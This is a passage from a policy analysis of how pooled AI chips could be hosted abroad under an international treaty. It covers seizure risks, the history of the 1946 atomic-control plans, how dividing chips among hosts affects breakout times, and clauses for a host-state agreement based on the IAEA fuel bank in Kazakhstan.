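One view is that hosting binds the UAE to the United States. Almost all the UAE's advanced chips come from Nvidia, the alternatives from AMD and Qualcomm need the same US approvals, and much of the software is American. The United States could also act against Emirati investments there, which the Federal Register rule values at over $1 trillion. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York state from 18 to 60 megawatts. If the UAE seized American chips in Abu Dhabi, it would put its supply of chips and software, its US investments and its military partnership with Washington at risk.

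The opposite view is that hosting gives the UAE leverage over the United States. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, host states could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute, and moving the sites would be expensive. It compares the risk with the concentration of advanced chip manufacturing in Taiwan, but expects AI data centres to be less concentrated. The United States might also have to promise more military protection to countries that hosted its computing power. Brookings wrote the paper from an American viewpoint to set out questions for later research, so the paper does not measure how much leverage a host would gain.

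Comments by Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute support both views. He told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is deliberately joining America's computing network as a way to gain autonomy over time. He also sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between Gulf states and the big American cloud companies, and doubts that a change of power in Congress would reverse the relationship.

The supplier has more leverage before the chips arrive, because it can refuse to send them. Once they are installed, it can threaten only to withhold replacements, newer models and other benefits. That threat is serious for a government that wants an AI industry for decades, but weak against one that believes a few weeks of computing will decide the contest. The UAE's behaviour so far fits the long-term aim, and nothing in the published terms suggests that it plans a seizure. Its ambitions still make it a riskier host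 over time, because its university programmes, research laboratory and national AI companies are building the expertise it would need to use seized chips quickly.

#### New US restrictions and a tax threat

The US tightened its terms in November 2026. Under the BIS rule on remote access, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100s, far more than the 16 in the MIRI draft. At half their peak speed in 8-bit precision, 750 H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days.

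The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre starts to provide restricted access, its operator must get US authorisation, even if the chips arrived lawfully. The penalty, however, is mostly restricted access to future chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

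BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting rules. The UAE is not among the five. Negotiators might shortlist Singapore as a host because it is small, rich and orderly, but an international body would now need the US government's consent to send American chips there.

On 20 November, Trump went further, threatening "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he said he would not allow a proposed site in Finland, and that he had not yet discussed the tax idea with his officials. He gave no rate or start date and did not say which companies would have to pay. *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (IBTimes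 UK, 2026) adds that he did not identify a legal power for the tax, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The threat was therefore not settled policy, and it came four months after his administration had eased exports to the UAE.

Trump's stated reason, for which he offered no evidence, was that China would otherwise take all the data centres. His threat may weaken one restraint on a host, the fear of losing future American chips. If Washington might stop the supply even if the host behaves well, the host has less to lose by seizing the chips it already has. The National reports that the threat could also speed up home-grown AI development in the Gulf, which would leave the host with more expertise and less dependence on its supplier.

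### Three hypothetical hosts

The scores below are rough judgements about a working site with 100,000 foreign-owned H100-equivalents. A score of 3 means the host's position gives the owners good protection against losing control of the chips, and 1 means it gives them little. The great power has leading AI companies of its own. The wealthy state has a growing AI industry, buys its chips abroad and relies on one great power for defence. The small neutral state is stable and has a modest grid, a small army and no AI industry.

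| Criterion | Great power | Wealthy state with AI ambitions | Small neutral state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of AI expertise | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Political stability | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Independence from great powers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to defend the site | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Power supply | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Losses from seizing | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The totals are too close to settle the choice, and they can hide a single weakness serious enough to lose the chips. The great power would be hard to invade, but it could use the site at once and would suffer least from sanctions, so it makes sense as a host only for chips it already has.

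The wealthy state has the most to lose, which is a good reason for restraint as long as it values its trade and investments. Because it scores low for independence, the other great power may never accept it. Its score for expertise will also fall as its industry grows. If the parties chose it anyway, they could limit the site to running older models and keep the weights of any model capable of AI research out of the building.

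The small neutral state is the least likely to seize the chips itself and the least able to stop someone else from seizing them. It would be a better host if it stored switched-off chips instead of running a data centre. It would then need little electricity, and an invader or a foreign buyer would have to spend months getting the chips to work, which would give other states time to respond. None of the three is a good place to send foreign chips for a large working site, and the parties would usually do better to monitor those chips where they already are.

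## Dividing the chips among several host states

If no single country is a safe host for a large working site, the parties could divide the chips among several countries, so that a government that seized its share would hold only part of the pool. Spreading the chips over many buildings in one country might protect them from attack but not from seizure, because the same government would control every building. American officials considered a similar division in 1946 for the plants that make material for atomic bombs.

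### The 1946 plan for atomic plants

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, approved a committee to study how the world might control atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the committee completed that March, called for an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own and run everything dangerous in the field, including uranium mines, research on explosives, and the reactors and separation plants that produce bomb material. Countries could do safer work under licence.

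*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspectors could not make national plants safe. It said its proposed system would be easier to police because any national uranium mine or separation plant would be illegal, and it is easier to detect a prohibited plant than to prove that a lawful one is being misused.

Any country hosting one of the Authority's plants could seize it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded that a United Nations force guarding the plants could be "little more than a token" against the host's own army, so it relied on location instead. The Authority's charter would include a plan for placing plants and stockpiles so that no nation had a dangerous advantage. If one government seized the plants on its territory, other governments would have similar plants on theirs and need not fall behind.

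The seizure would also be an unmistakable warning. The committee estimated that the seizing country would need at least a year to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. To preserve that delay, the Authority would keep stockpiles small and, where possible, treat the material to make it unsuitable for bombs.

This meant choosing host countries for strategic balance, even though many countries would want the reactors for their electricity. A government could choose the site within its borders only after the Authority had decided that the country should have a plant.

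Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a modified version on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the idea of distributing the plants around the world but put much more emphasis on punishment. Seizing one of the Authority's plants would be an international crime, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the penalty. Baruch thought a country might produce a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. His estimate was for a single bomb, whereas the committee's "year or more" was for enough bombs to be militarily useful.

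### Why the Soviet Union refused

The Soviet Union answered five days later with its own plan. It wanted to ban atomic weapons first, while the United States wanted a working control system before it gave up its bombs. Soviet negotiators also objected to an international agency owning and managing plants on Soviet soil, and they refused to give up the veto. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the Baruch Plan in October as a way to preserve the American atomic monopoly.

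That complaint had some basis. The division of plants would protect other countries only once the Authority had built plants outside the United States, which would take years. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured its American readers that the United States would have facilities throughout that period, and so would be well placed if the plan broke down. Meanwhile, other countries would have to open their uranium deposits to the Authority, because the plan began with control of raw materials.

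A scheme for dividing AI chips would start from a similar imbalance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts almost three-quarters of advanced clusters in the United States. If chips are distributed roughly as clusters are, dividing the pool into five equal shares would require the United States to give up more than half of the pooled chips. It would want safeguards working before it shipped them, and the other hosts would have no capacity to balance it until the chips arrived.

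At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council was enough to block the plan, which a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, calls a dead letter by early 1947. Negotiators later discussed another form of division, national quotas for atomic production. The Soviet *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948) allowed delegates to discuss quotas but said this would not commit Moscow to accepting any. The Soviet Union still held that quotas were useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

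A fairer distribution of plants would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Andrei Gromyko, his negotiator at the UN, said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined" because the two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. The Authority never built a plant, so the episode doesn't show whether spreading plants among rivals would have restrained a host. It is better evidence of how hard such a division is to negotiate.

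### One million chips among one, five or ten hosts

Suppose a pool contains one million H100-equivalents in working data centres, divided equally among the host states. The table again assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and it counts only computing time. The last column assumes that each host has a 1 percent chance of seizing its chips in any year. That figure is illustrative, because no government has yet hosted such a site.

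| Hosts | Chips per host | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Capacity held by the other hosts | Chance of at least one seizure in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 5.8 days | None | 10% |
| 5 | 200,000 | 29 days | 4 times the seizer's | 39% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 58 days | 9 times the seizer's | 63% |

Dividing the chips among ten host states instead of one adds 52 days to the breakout time. The relative increase is largest when the site is already running.

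The capacity held elsewhere could let other countries catch up. With five hosts, the four that kept their promises could together complete the same run in about a week, so they would finish first if they started within three weeks of the seizer. With ten hosts, the other nine could start about seven weeks after the seizer and still catch up. This assumes that they could combine their sites into one training run. Working alone, each would take as long as the seizer and, having started later, would finish later.

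Whether the other hosts should start such a run depends on what they fear. If they mainly fear that a rival will get ahead, their spare capacity may deter a seizure, as the 1946 committee intended. But if they fear superintelligence no matter who builds it, as Scher and colleagues do, a second forbidden training run makes things worse. Their chips would then be no defence, and dividing the chips among hosts would help only by giving governments more days to stop the first run.

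Even between ordinary rivals, the balance may be less stable than it was for nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, while there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A modest nuclear arsenal can deter a country with a much larger one, but a country a few weeks behind in AI might have no equivalent protection if the leader used those weeks to speed up its own research.

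### More hosts, more possible seizures

The chance of at least one seizure in ten years is

1 − 0.99^(10n)

where n is the number of hosts. Each host has to get through ten years without a seizure, so ten hosts have to get through 100 host-years between them.

Dividing the chips does not, however, change the average loss. If a single host holds a million chips and has a 1 percent yearly risk of seizing them, the pool loses an average of 10,000 chips a year. The average is the same if ten hosts hold 100,000 chips each and each has the same risk. Division replaces a small chance of losing everything with a larger chance of losing a part. This helps if a part is too small to be dangerous. If 100,000 chips are already enough for a catastrophe, ten hosts make the catastrophe more than six times as likely as one host would.

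The 1 percent yearly risk for each host might also change with the number of hosts. A government that seized a tenth of the pool would gain less than one that seized all of it, and would know that nine times as much capacity lay outside its control. To bring the ten-year risk for ten hosts back down to 10 percent, each host's yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.1 percent. That would require a very strong incentive not to seize the chips. The parties would also presumably choose their most reliable hosts first, so the tenth host is likely to be a worse risk than the first.

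The formula also assumes that the hosts decide independently, which is unlikely. Two hosts that depend on the same great power might seize their chips at its request. A war or a financial crash could lead several governments at once to conclude that the agreement was finished. Links like these lower the chance that at least one host will seize its chips, but they make any seizure more likely to involve several hosts. In the extreme case, five hosts that always acted together would have the same 10 percent risk of a seizure as a single host, but they would seize the whole pool.

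Hosts may also copy one another. If a first seizure gave each remaining host an independent 20 percent chance of following, the chance that at least one would follow would be 59 percent in a group of five and 87 percent in a group of ten. In 1946 the committee treated this reaction as a protection, since the other nations were supposed to take over the plants on their own territory. For chips, however, defensive seizures would end inspections in every country that carried them out.

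### Collusion and training across sites

Two of the five hosts acting together would have 400,000 chips and could reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 14 days. The other three would have only one and a half times as many chips. Two of ten hosts would have 200,000 chips, the same as one host in a group of five. Going from five hosts to ten therefore weakens each pair, but it also increases the number of possible pairs from 10 to 45. The parties could make collusion harder by choosing hosts from opposing alliances, but each side would then have to accept some hosts it distrusts.

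These times assume that the colluding hosts can use their separate sites as a single site. But chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and connections between countries are slower than the cables inside a data centre, so the chips would spend more time waiting. Engineers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while before merging the copies, but the merged model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

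If training across more than one site halved the useful work per chip, two of the five hosts pooling their 400,000 chips would train no faster than one host with 200,000. Three hosts working together would finish in about 19 days, compared with 29 for one host.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post from summer 2026, puts the largest successful decentralised training run at about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. If the frontier model is Grok 4, that would be about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or half the limit in the MIRI draft. This is only slight reassurance about collusion, because decentralised projects tend to link many small groups of chips over ordinary internet connections, whereas two governments would have to link only two very large sites and could pay for a dedicated line. Developers are also getting better at decentralised training.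 Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases several proposed institutions on control of computing power and accepts that significant advances in distributed training would make the case for them much weaker.

The colluding hosts could also avoid the problem by dividing the work. One might do the main training run while the other tested training recipes or ran copies of an existing model to do research. They would need to exchange only code, results and occasional copies of the weights. Inspectors should therefore count the chips of closely allied hosts together, even if nobody has shown that their sites can train one large model.

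### The smallest dangerous share

The size of a safe share depends on how long other states need to respond. If they need T seconds, the largest share that cannot finish a run of C FLOP in that time is C / (T × 10¹⁵) chips. The next table applies this formula to the same pool of one million chips. Its last column assumes that better algorithms reduce the necessary computation to a ninth, as two more years of the historical trend would do.

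| Time other states need | Largest safe share for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Hosts needed | Hosts needed if algorithms cut the computation to a ninth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 193,000 chips | 6 | 47 |
| 90 days | 64,000 chips | 16 | 140 |
| 180 days | 32,000 chips | 32 | 280 |

Finding six hosts might be possible, but finding sixteen would be very difficult, and there are fewer than 280 countries. If the chips took months to restart, each host could safely hold more of them, because other states could begin responding before the seizer got the site working.

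No realistic division would keep a host below the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A host with about 130 chips could reach that limit in 90 days, so the parties would have to divide the pool among nearly 8,000 hosts. The table also does not apply if the danger comes from running an existing model that can do AI research, because that requires no training run. Division therefore helps against a host that has to train a very large model from scratch, but it helps much less once powerful models or efficient training methods are widely available.

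Plan A, the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, divides computing power for another reason, which is to prevent any company or government from winning the AI race outright. Middle powers receive a share for joining the deal. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario has about ten companies in three to six countries by 2035, each with at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. The shares are deliberately large enough to train models at the permitted limit, so they are also worth seizing. To protect against misuse, the plan relies on China or the United States eventually being able to halt the chips from outside, rather than on keeping any share too small to be dangerous.

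### Reciprocal hosting

The United States and China could also host part of each other's stock. Suppose each owns 500,000 H100-equivalents and sends 200,000 of them to the other. If China seized the American chips on its territory, the United States could respond by seizing the Chinese chips it hosts. Neither would have to find a third country willing to confiscate a great power's property.

After the exchange, each country still has 500,000 chips on its soil, enough to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days if all of them work. But it could immediately use only the 300,000 it owns, and with those alone the run would take 19 days. The other 200,000 would have foreign administrators and unfamiliar software, and perhaps locks that only the owner could open. Reciprocal hosting therefore gives little protection unless the owner can make its chips hard for the host to use.

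The arrangement does reduce the pressure to act first in a crisis. Each side holds the rival's chips as hostages, and those chips will still be there the next day. A government planning to break out would want to bring its own chips home beforehand, but asking to do so would alert the other side. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice for transfers, which would make such a withdrawal hard to hide.

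Dividing the chips equally among five or more hosts leaves each with less hardware and does not depend on trust between two particular rivals. Under reciprocal hosting, only two hosts could seize chips, which reduces the ten-year chance of a seizure to about 18 percent on the same illustrative assumption. But each would host half the pool, and they are the two countries with the most AI expertise. Smaller countries would host no chips and so would have no hostages of their own.

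The exchange might not be equal in practice, either. Two stocks of chips with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ in reliability and in the software they need, and Chinese engineers have more experience with Nvidia chips than American engineers have with Chinese ones. Each side would also give its rival hardware to take apart and study. The US government is restricting Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries, so it seems unlikely to agree to ship chips to China.

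### Shared ownership and shared location

A scheme with many owners may still have only one possible seizer if all its plants are in one country. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to create Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for power stations. They share its ownership, and each has an enrichment plant on its territory. If one of them seized its plant, the other two would still have theirs. That is close to the balance the 1946 committee wanted, although it leaves each country with a working plant that it could try to misuse.

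The joint project also spread knowledge. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm that helped develop the project's centrifuges, and he took home designs that helped Pakistan build its own enrichment programme. A scheme that put AI data centres in ten countries would train local staff in each, and some of those staff might take what they learned elsewhere.

France founded Eurodif with several partners in 1973. The partners shared ownership, but the only enrichment plant was in southern France. After Sweden left the project, Iran acquired an indirect stake of about 10 percent through a joint company with France. Iran also lent $1 billion towards the plant. In return, it expected about a tenth of the enriched uranium.

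The stake gave Iran a financial interest and a contractual claim on the plant's output, but not the enrichment technology or physical control over the plant. After the 1979 revolution the new government stopped its payments, and Iran and France spent years arguing over the loan and the uranium. They settled in 1991, when France agreed to repay the money. Iran kept its indirect shareholding but never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

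For anyone worried about an Iranian bomb, this was a good result, since Iran could not seize a plant in France. France could have seized the whole plant, but it had little reason to because it already had nuclear weapons. If ten governments jointly bought a million AI chips in equal shares and put them all in one country, the other nine would be in Iran's position. They would own 90 percent of the chips, but the host could seize them all and reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 5.8 days. The number of hosts in the calculation is therefore the number of countries where the chips are located, regardless of how many shareholders there are.

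Non-host owners would also have to consider whether they could rely on the computing time they had paid for. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home instead of depending on foreign suppliers. An owner that lost access to a pooled data centre might likewise decide to build its own.

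## Writing the host-state agreement

Each host has to make promises about the chips in its territory, however the parties divide them. A host-state agreement is a treaty between the host and an international body or the chips' owner that sets out these promises. It covers who holds title, who may enter the building and how the chips can leave. Chips from abroad need all of these clauses, but if inspectors only monitor a country's own chips in place, the clauses on access and inspectors matter most.

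The best working model is a fuel store in eastern Kazakhstan, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere. According to the IAEA (2019), this is about enough for one complete core of a large power reactor. The host agreement took effect in January 2017, and its French text is the IAEA's *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017).

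Kazakhstan has never had much reason to break this agreement. Its national atomic company is the world's largest producer of natural uranium, and low-enriched uranium is useless for a bomb without further enrichment. A host with 100,000 AI chips would gain far more by seizing them, so the fuel bank is more useful as a model for drafting than as evidence of how such a host would behave.

### Title to the chips and the weights

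The IAEA owns the uranium, although the warehouse belongs to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, the local company that runs the site. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, companies can keep title to their chips. Those chips would be ordinary commercial goods, without the protection from the host's courts and tax office that treaties often give an international body's property.

The Kazakh agreement defines IAEA property to include things the IAEA holds or administers as well as things it owns. If a chip agreement used a similar definition, a company could place its chips under an international body's administration and keep title to them, and the chips would have the same protection as the body's own property.

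The agreement also limits what Kazakhstan hosts to 60 cylinders of uranium enriched to about 5 percent. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reports that Kazakhstan has come up as a possible custodian for Iran's uranium. Iran's most sensitive material is far more enriched than that, so the two sides would need a separate agreement to store it. A chip agreement needs a similar ceiling, set in H100-equivalents. Without one, the owners could replace old chips with faster ones and multiply the computing power the host could seize.

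Legal title protects model weights less than it protects chips, because a host can copy weights without removing anything. Estonia runs the same risk with the government databases it keeps in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. If Luxembourg copied them, Estonia would still have the data, but it would no longer be secret. Under the Kazakh agreement, the IAEA's archives, including computer files, are inviolable wherever they are. A chip agreement could give weights the same status and forbid the host from copying them.

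### Inviolability and its exceptions

Inviolability means that host authorities may not enter premises or take property without consent. In Kazakhstan, the IAEA's Director General must give that consent, with three exceptions: Kazakh regulators may carry out safety inspections, the plant's staff may do their contracted work, and the government may respond to an actual or threatened emergency or danger if it can't wait for consent. The plant must record each entry and report it to the IAEA.

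The emergency exception makes sense for a chemical that could leak, but at a data centre the host government could use it as a pretext for seizing the chips. The government could announce that hackers were attacking the machines, send in its own engineers and stay. A chip agreement should therefore limit emergency entry to fires, floods and rescues. It should also require an inspector to be present, set a deadline for leaving and forbid the host's staff to log in to the machines.

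Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019) that Estonia's site in Luxembourg is "our territory, our jurisdiction". Estonia had tried a Microsoft cloud in 2014 and found that it gave too little control. Estonia now pays Luxembourg €200,000 to €300,000 a year for hosting.

Sikkut's description goes further than the law does. Inviolable premises, including ordinary embassies, remain part of the host's territory. The Kazakh agreement explicitly applies Kazakh law to the fuel bank and lets Kazakh courts hear cases about it, except where the agreement provides otherwise. The drafters of a chip agreement would therefore have to find and exclude every local law that could give the host access, such as rules on electricity rationing or data disclosure. Kazakhstan must also tell the IAEA immediately about any change in its law that could affect the fuel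 bank. A similar duty would be useful in a chip agreement.

### Taxes and court orders

A host could seize chips by imposing a heavy tax on computing power, declaring the owner in default and sending bailiffs to collect the hardware. Kazakhstan has agreed not to tax the IAEA's property or charge customs duties on it, but this exemption does not cover property that the IAEA holds but does not own. If companies kept title to their chips, the host-state agreement would have to exempt those companies by name.

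Kazakhstan has also given up the power to search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate IAEA property. The IAEA's general treaty on immunities (UK Treaty Series, 1962) protects the agency's property "wherever located and by whomsoever held". Similar wording would cover chips that a contractor had moved to another building. The IAEA can waive its immunity from lawsuits, but a waiver never extends to enforcement, so someone who won a case still could not take the uranium as payment. At a pooled facility, such a rule would also stop an owner's creditors from seizing the chips.

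### Inspectors, local staff and guards

Under the agreement attached to the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016, English translation), Kazakhstan must give IAEA officials visas quickly and without charge, and it may not expel them for doing their jobs. The officials are immune from arrest, and their papers are inviolable.

A government planning a seizure might begin by accusing inspectors of spying. The Kazakh agreement would require it to consult the IAEA first and, if they disagreed, go to arbitration. Even if the arbitrators found an abuse, Kazakhstan could withdraw privileges only from the person responsible and could not obstruct the IAEA's main work.

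Local staff have much less protection. IAEA officials who are Kazakh citizens have immunity for their official acts but not from arrest, and the agreement gives the plant's own workers no immunity. In a data centre, local technicians may hold the passwords and know how to restart the network, and the host can threaten or detain them. One precaution is to give the most powerful administrator accounts only to people with full immunity.

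The host also supplies the guards. Kazakh police protect the warehouse, and the plant has the main responsibility for its security. The IAEA may add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment, including some to guard against sabotage and forcible seizure. This equipment would warn the IAEA of a seizure but could not hold off the police. The same would be true at a data centre, so the agreement should give the international body control of the doors and alarms and keep the host's guards outside the building, which would make the guards' presence inside a clear violation.

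The IAEA also had the right to keep the uranium out of the warehouse until it was satisfied with the arrangements. The owners of AI chips could go further by sending them in batches and stopping if the host broke the clauses on access.

### Removal and transit

An owner that loses confidence in the host needs to get its chips out quickly. Kazakhstan may not prohibit or restrict exports of IAEA property, but the IAEA must send a list of the goods 90 days in advance and details of the transport 30 days in advance. This would be far too slow for chips, because a host with 100,000 working H100-equivalents could seize the site when it received the list and finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in 58 days, before the planned removal date. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is safer. It requires 14 days' notice and allows emergency transfers that the parties report as soon as they can.

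The right to remove property is worth little if neighbouring states refuse to let it through. Kazakhstan has no access to the open sea, so the IAEA made a transit agreement with Russia. The IAEA reports that its governing board approved this agreement together with the host agreement. It later signed a transit agreement with China as well, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese transit assured for LEU Bank*. This second agreement gives the IAEA another route if Russia refuses passage.

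The uranium bank also needed contracts with transport companies. *The EU co-funded Low Enriched Uranium Bank becomes operational*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists separate contracts with Kazakh and Russian carriers. The first shipment went by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Kazakhstan.

Moving 100,000 H100 chips by air in their servers would take at least a dozen large cargo planes. Each eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the full load would weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes. The planes would need permission to cross neighbouring countries, and owners should obtain it before the chips arrive, while they can still choose another host.

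### Disputes and duties that outlast the agreement

If Kazakhstan and the IAEA cannot settle a dispute by talking, it goes to three arbitrators. Each side chooses one, and those two choose the third. If one side delays, the other must wait six months before asking the President of the International Court of Justice to fill the place. The first two arbitrators then have six months to agree on the third. A host could therefore delay the tribunal for almost a year, while its breakout might take 65 days.

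Disputes move much faster under the MIRI draft. A party accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then demand more monitoring, require the party to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself or against a host it was protecting.

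A host agreement can avoid much of this argument by defining the most important violation in advance. For example, it could let the head of the international body certify a breach, without a vote, if the host keeps inspectors out for 24 hours. Other states could then respond at once, and arbitrators could decide on compensation later.

The Kazakh agreement lasts ten years and renews automatically unless either side gives at least a year's notice. Either side can end it a year after giving notice of a serious breach by the other. The clauses on liability and disputes stay in force afterwards, as do any needed to wind up the fuel bank. If Kazakhstan's breach forces the uranium out of the country, Kazakhstan pays for the move. A chip agreement should state explicitly that title, inviolability and the right of removal continue until the final chip has left the country.

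### When governments take the property anyway

#### The US embassy in Tehran

Few places have stronger legal protection than an embassy. On 4 November 1979, Iranian militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice ruled on the case on 24 May 1980, though Iran refused to appear. The court did not attribute the first attack to the Iranian state but found that Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. It also found that the occupation became an act of the state when Iran's leaders later endorsed it.

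The court also rejected the idea that American misconduct could excuse the occupation, because diplomatic law already lets a host break off relations or expel diplomats who abuse their position. A chip agreement could likewise list what a host may do about a misbehaving inspector or owner, and rule out seizing the site.

The judges ordered Iran to release the hostages, return the embassy and pay compensation. Iran did not comply, and the last 52 hostages went free only in January 1981, about eight months later, after Algeria brokered a settlement. By then the United States had frozen around $12 billion of Iranian assets. Holding that money outside Iran's reach gave Washington something to bargain with, and part of it went into a fund to pay American claims against Iran.

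#### Foreign aircraft in Russia

When Western sanctions forced foreign companies to end their aircraft leases with Russian airlines in 2022, more than 400 planes worth about $10 billion were still in Russia. The leases required the airlines to return them, and Russia had joined the Cape Town Convention, a treaty meant to help owners recover leased aircraft. But the Russian government restricted aircraft exports on 10 March and soon allowed airlines to put the planes on the Russian register. The airlines kept flying many of them, mostly at home and to countries unlikely to impound them.

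Some owners later received settlements paid with Russian money, and others claimed on their insurance. In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled that war-risk insurers had to pay a group of leasing companies, and that the companies had lost their aircraft on the day of the export restriction. AerCap, the largest aircraft lessor, won just over $1 billion.

The ruling came more than three years after the loss and did not bring any planes back. Insurance could likewise compensate the owner of seized chips, but it would do nothing for the rest of the world if the host had used the chips to train a forbidden model.

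#### The Dutch order against Nexperia

Nexperia, a Netherlands-based company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and electronics. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency supply law to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year. He said serious management failings threatened Europe's supply of chips. A Dutch court separately suspended the chief executive and gave most control of the shares to others, so Wingtech lost control of Nexperia while still owning it.

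China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70 percent of the chips the company makes in Europe. Carmakers warned of shortages, and some cut production. After talks, China eased the ban for civilian uses, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November.

The owner's government had found effective leverage over the host, but getting the order suspended still took 50 days. If the host had begun training on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the day of the order, it would have been eight days from finishing a run the size of Grok 4's by the time the order was suspended.

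### Unlawful seizure and emergency powers

The Netherlands is a stable democracy, and its minister acted under an existing law. A state hosting AI chips might also use existing law to seize them, citing a power shortage, a cyberattack or a threat to national security and insisting that it was protecting the site. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation, to gather the chips in the first place. A later government could use the same power to take control of the pooled facility.

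An order to seize the chips could be legal under the host state's own law and still violate the host agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty. If the host promised not to take the chips at all, seizing them would violate the agreement even if it paid compensation.

The host might still argue that international law excuses it. The agreement between Luxembourg and Estonia (2022) defines force majeure as an unforeseeable event beyond the parties' control that prevents them from meeting their obligations. That could cover an earthquake that cuts off the electricity, but it would not cover a government's decision to send in soldiers.

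A plea of necessity is more open to abuse. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and if it does not seriously harm the essential interests of others. A host could claim that a rival's secret AI project left it no choice. But a state cannot plead necessity if the obligation itself excludes the plea. The host-state agreement can therefore exclude it, so that taking control of the chips is a violation whatever reason the host gives.

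### Why twelve months' notice does not prevent seizure

Scher and colleagues' draft sets unusually strict withdrawal terms. A state may leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must help the other parties confirm that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI. It must also move its chipmaking equipment and all its clusters above the 16-chip threshold to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable.

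Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their removal terms go further than the withdrawal clauses they readily found in past treaties. By comparison, a state can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention with 90 days' notice.

These terms close the loophole of lawful withdrawal, but only for a state that gives notice. A host that wants to use the chips can expel the inspectors instead, and a 65-day breakout would take less than a fifth of the notice period. The terms may even discourage lawful withdrawal, because a government that wants to keep the chips would gain nothing by announcing its departure, except perhaps time to prepare a seizure. The parties should therefore begin removing the chips as soon as they receive notice.

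### What the agreement can still do

A treaty will not stop a host that has decided to seize its chips, but it can help other states recognise the violation quickly and act together. Without clear terms, they might spend the first week debating whether the host was dealing with a real emergency. A certificate of breach after 24 hours would give them a common basis for responding, and banks and suppliers could have orders ready to take effect when it arrived.

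Scher and colleagues also want the parties to authorise responses in advance. Their draft allows a state to take "Protective Actions" against dangerous AI development, from cyber sabotage to military attack. Except in emergencies, the state should first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against measured action. A host that had signed would have accepted these terms, which would weaken any later claim to be a victim of aggression.

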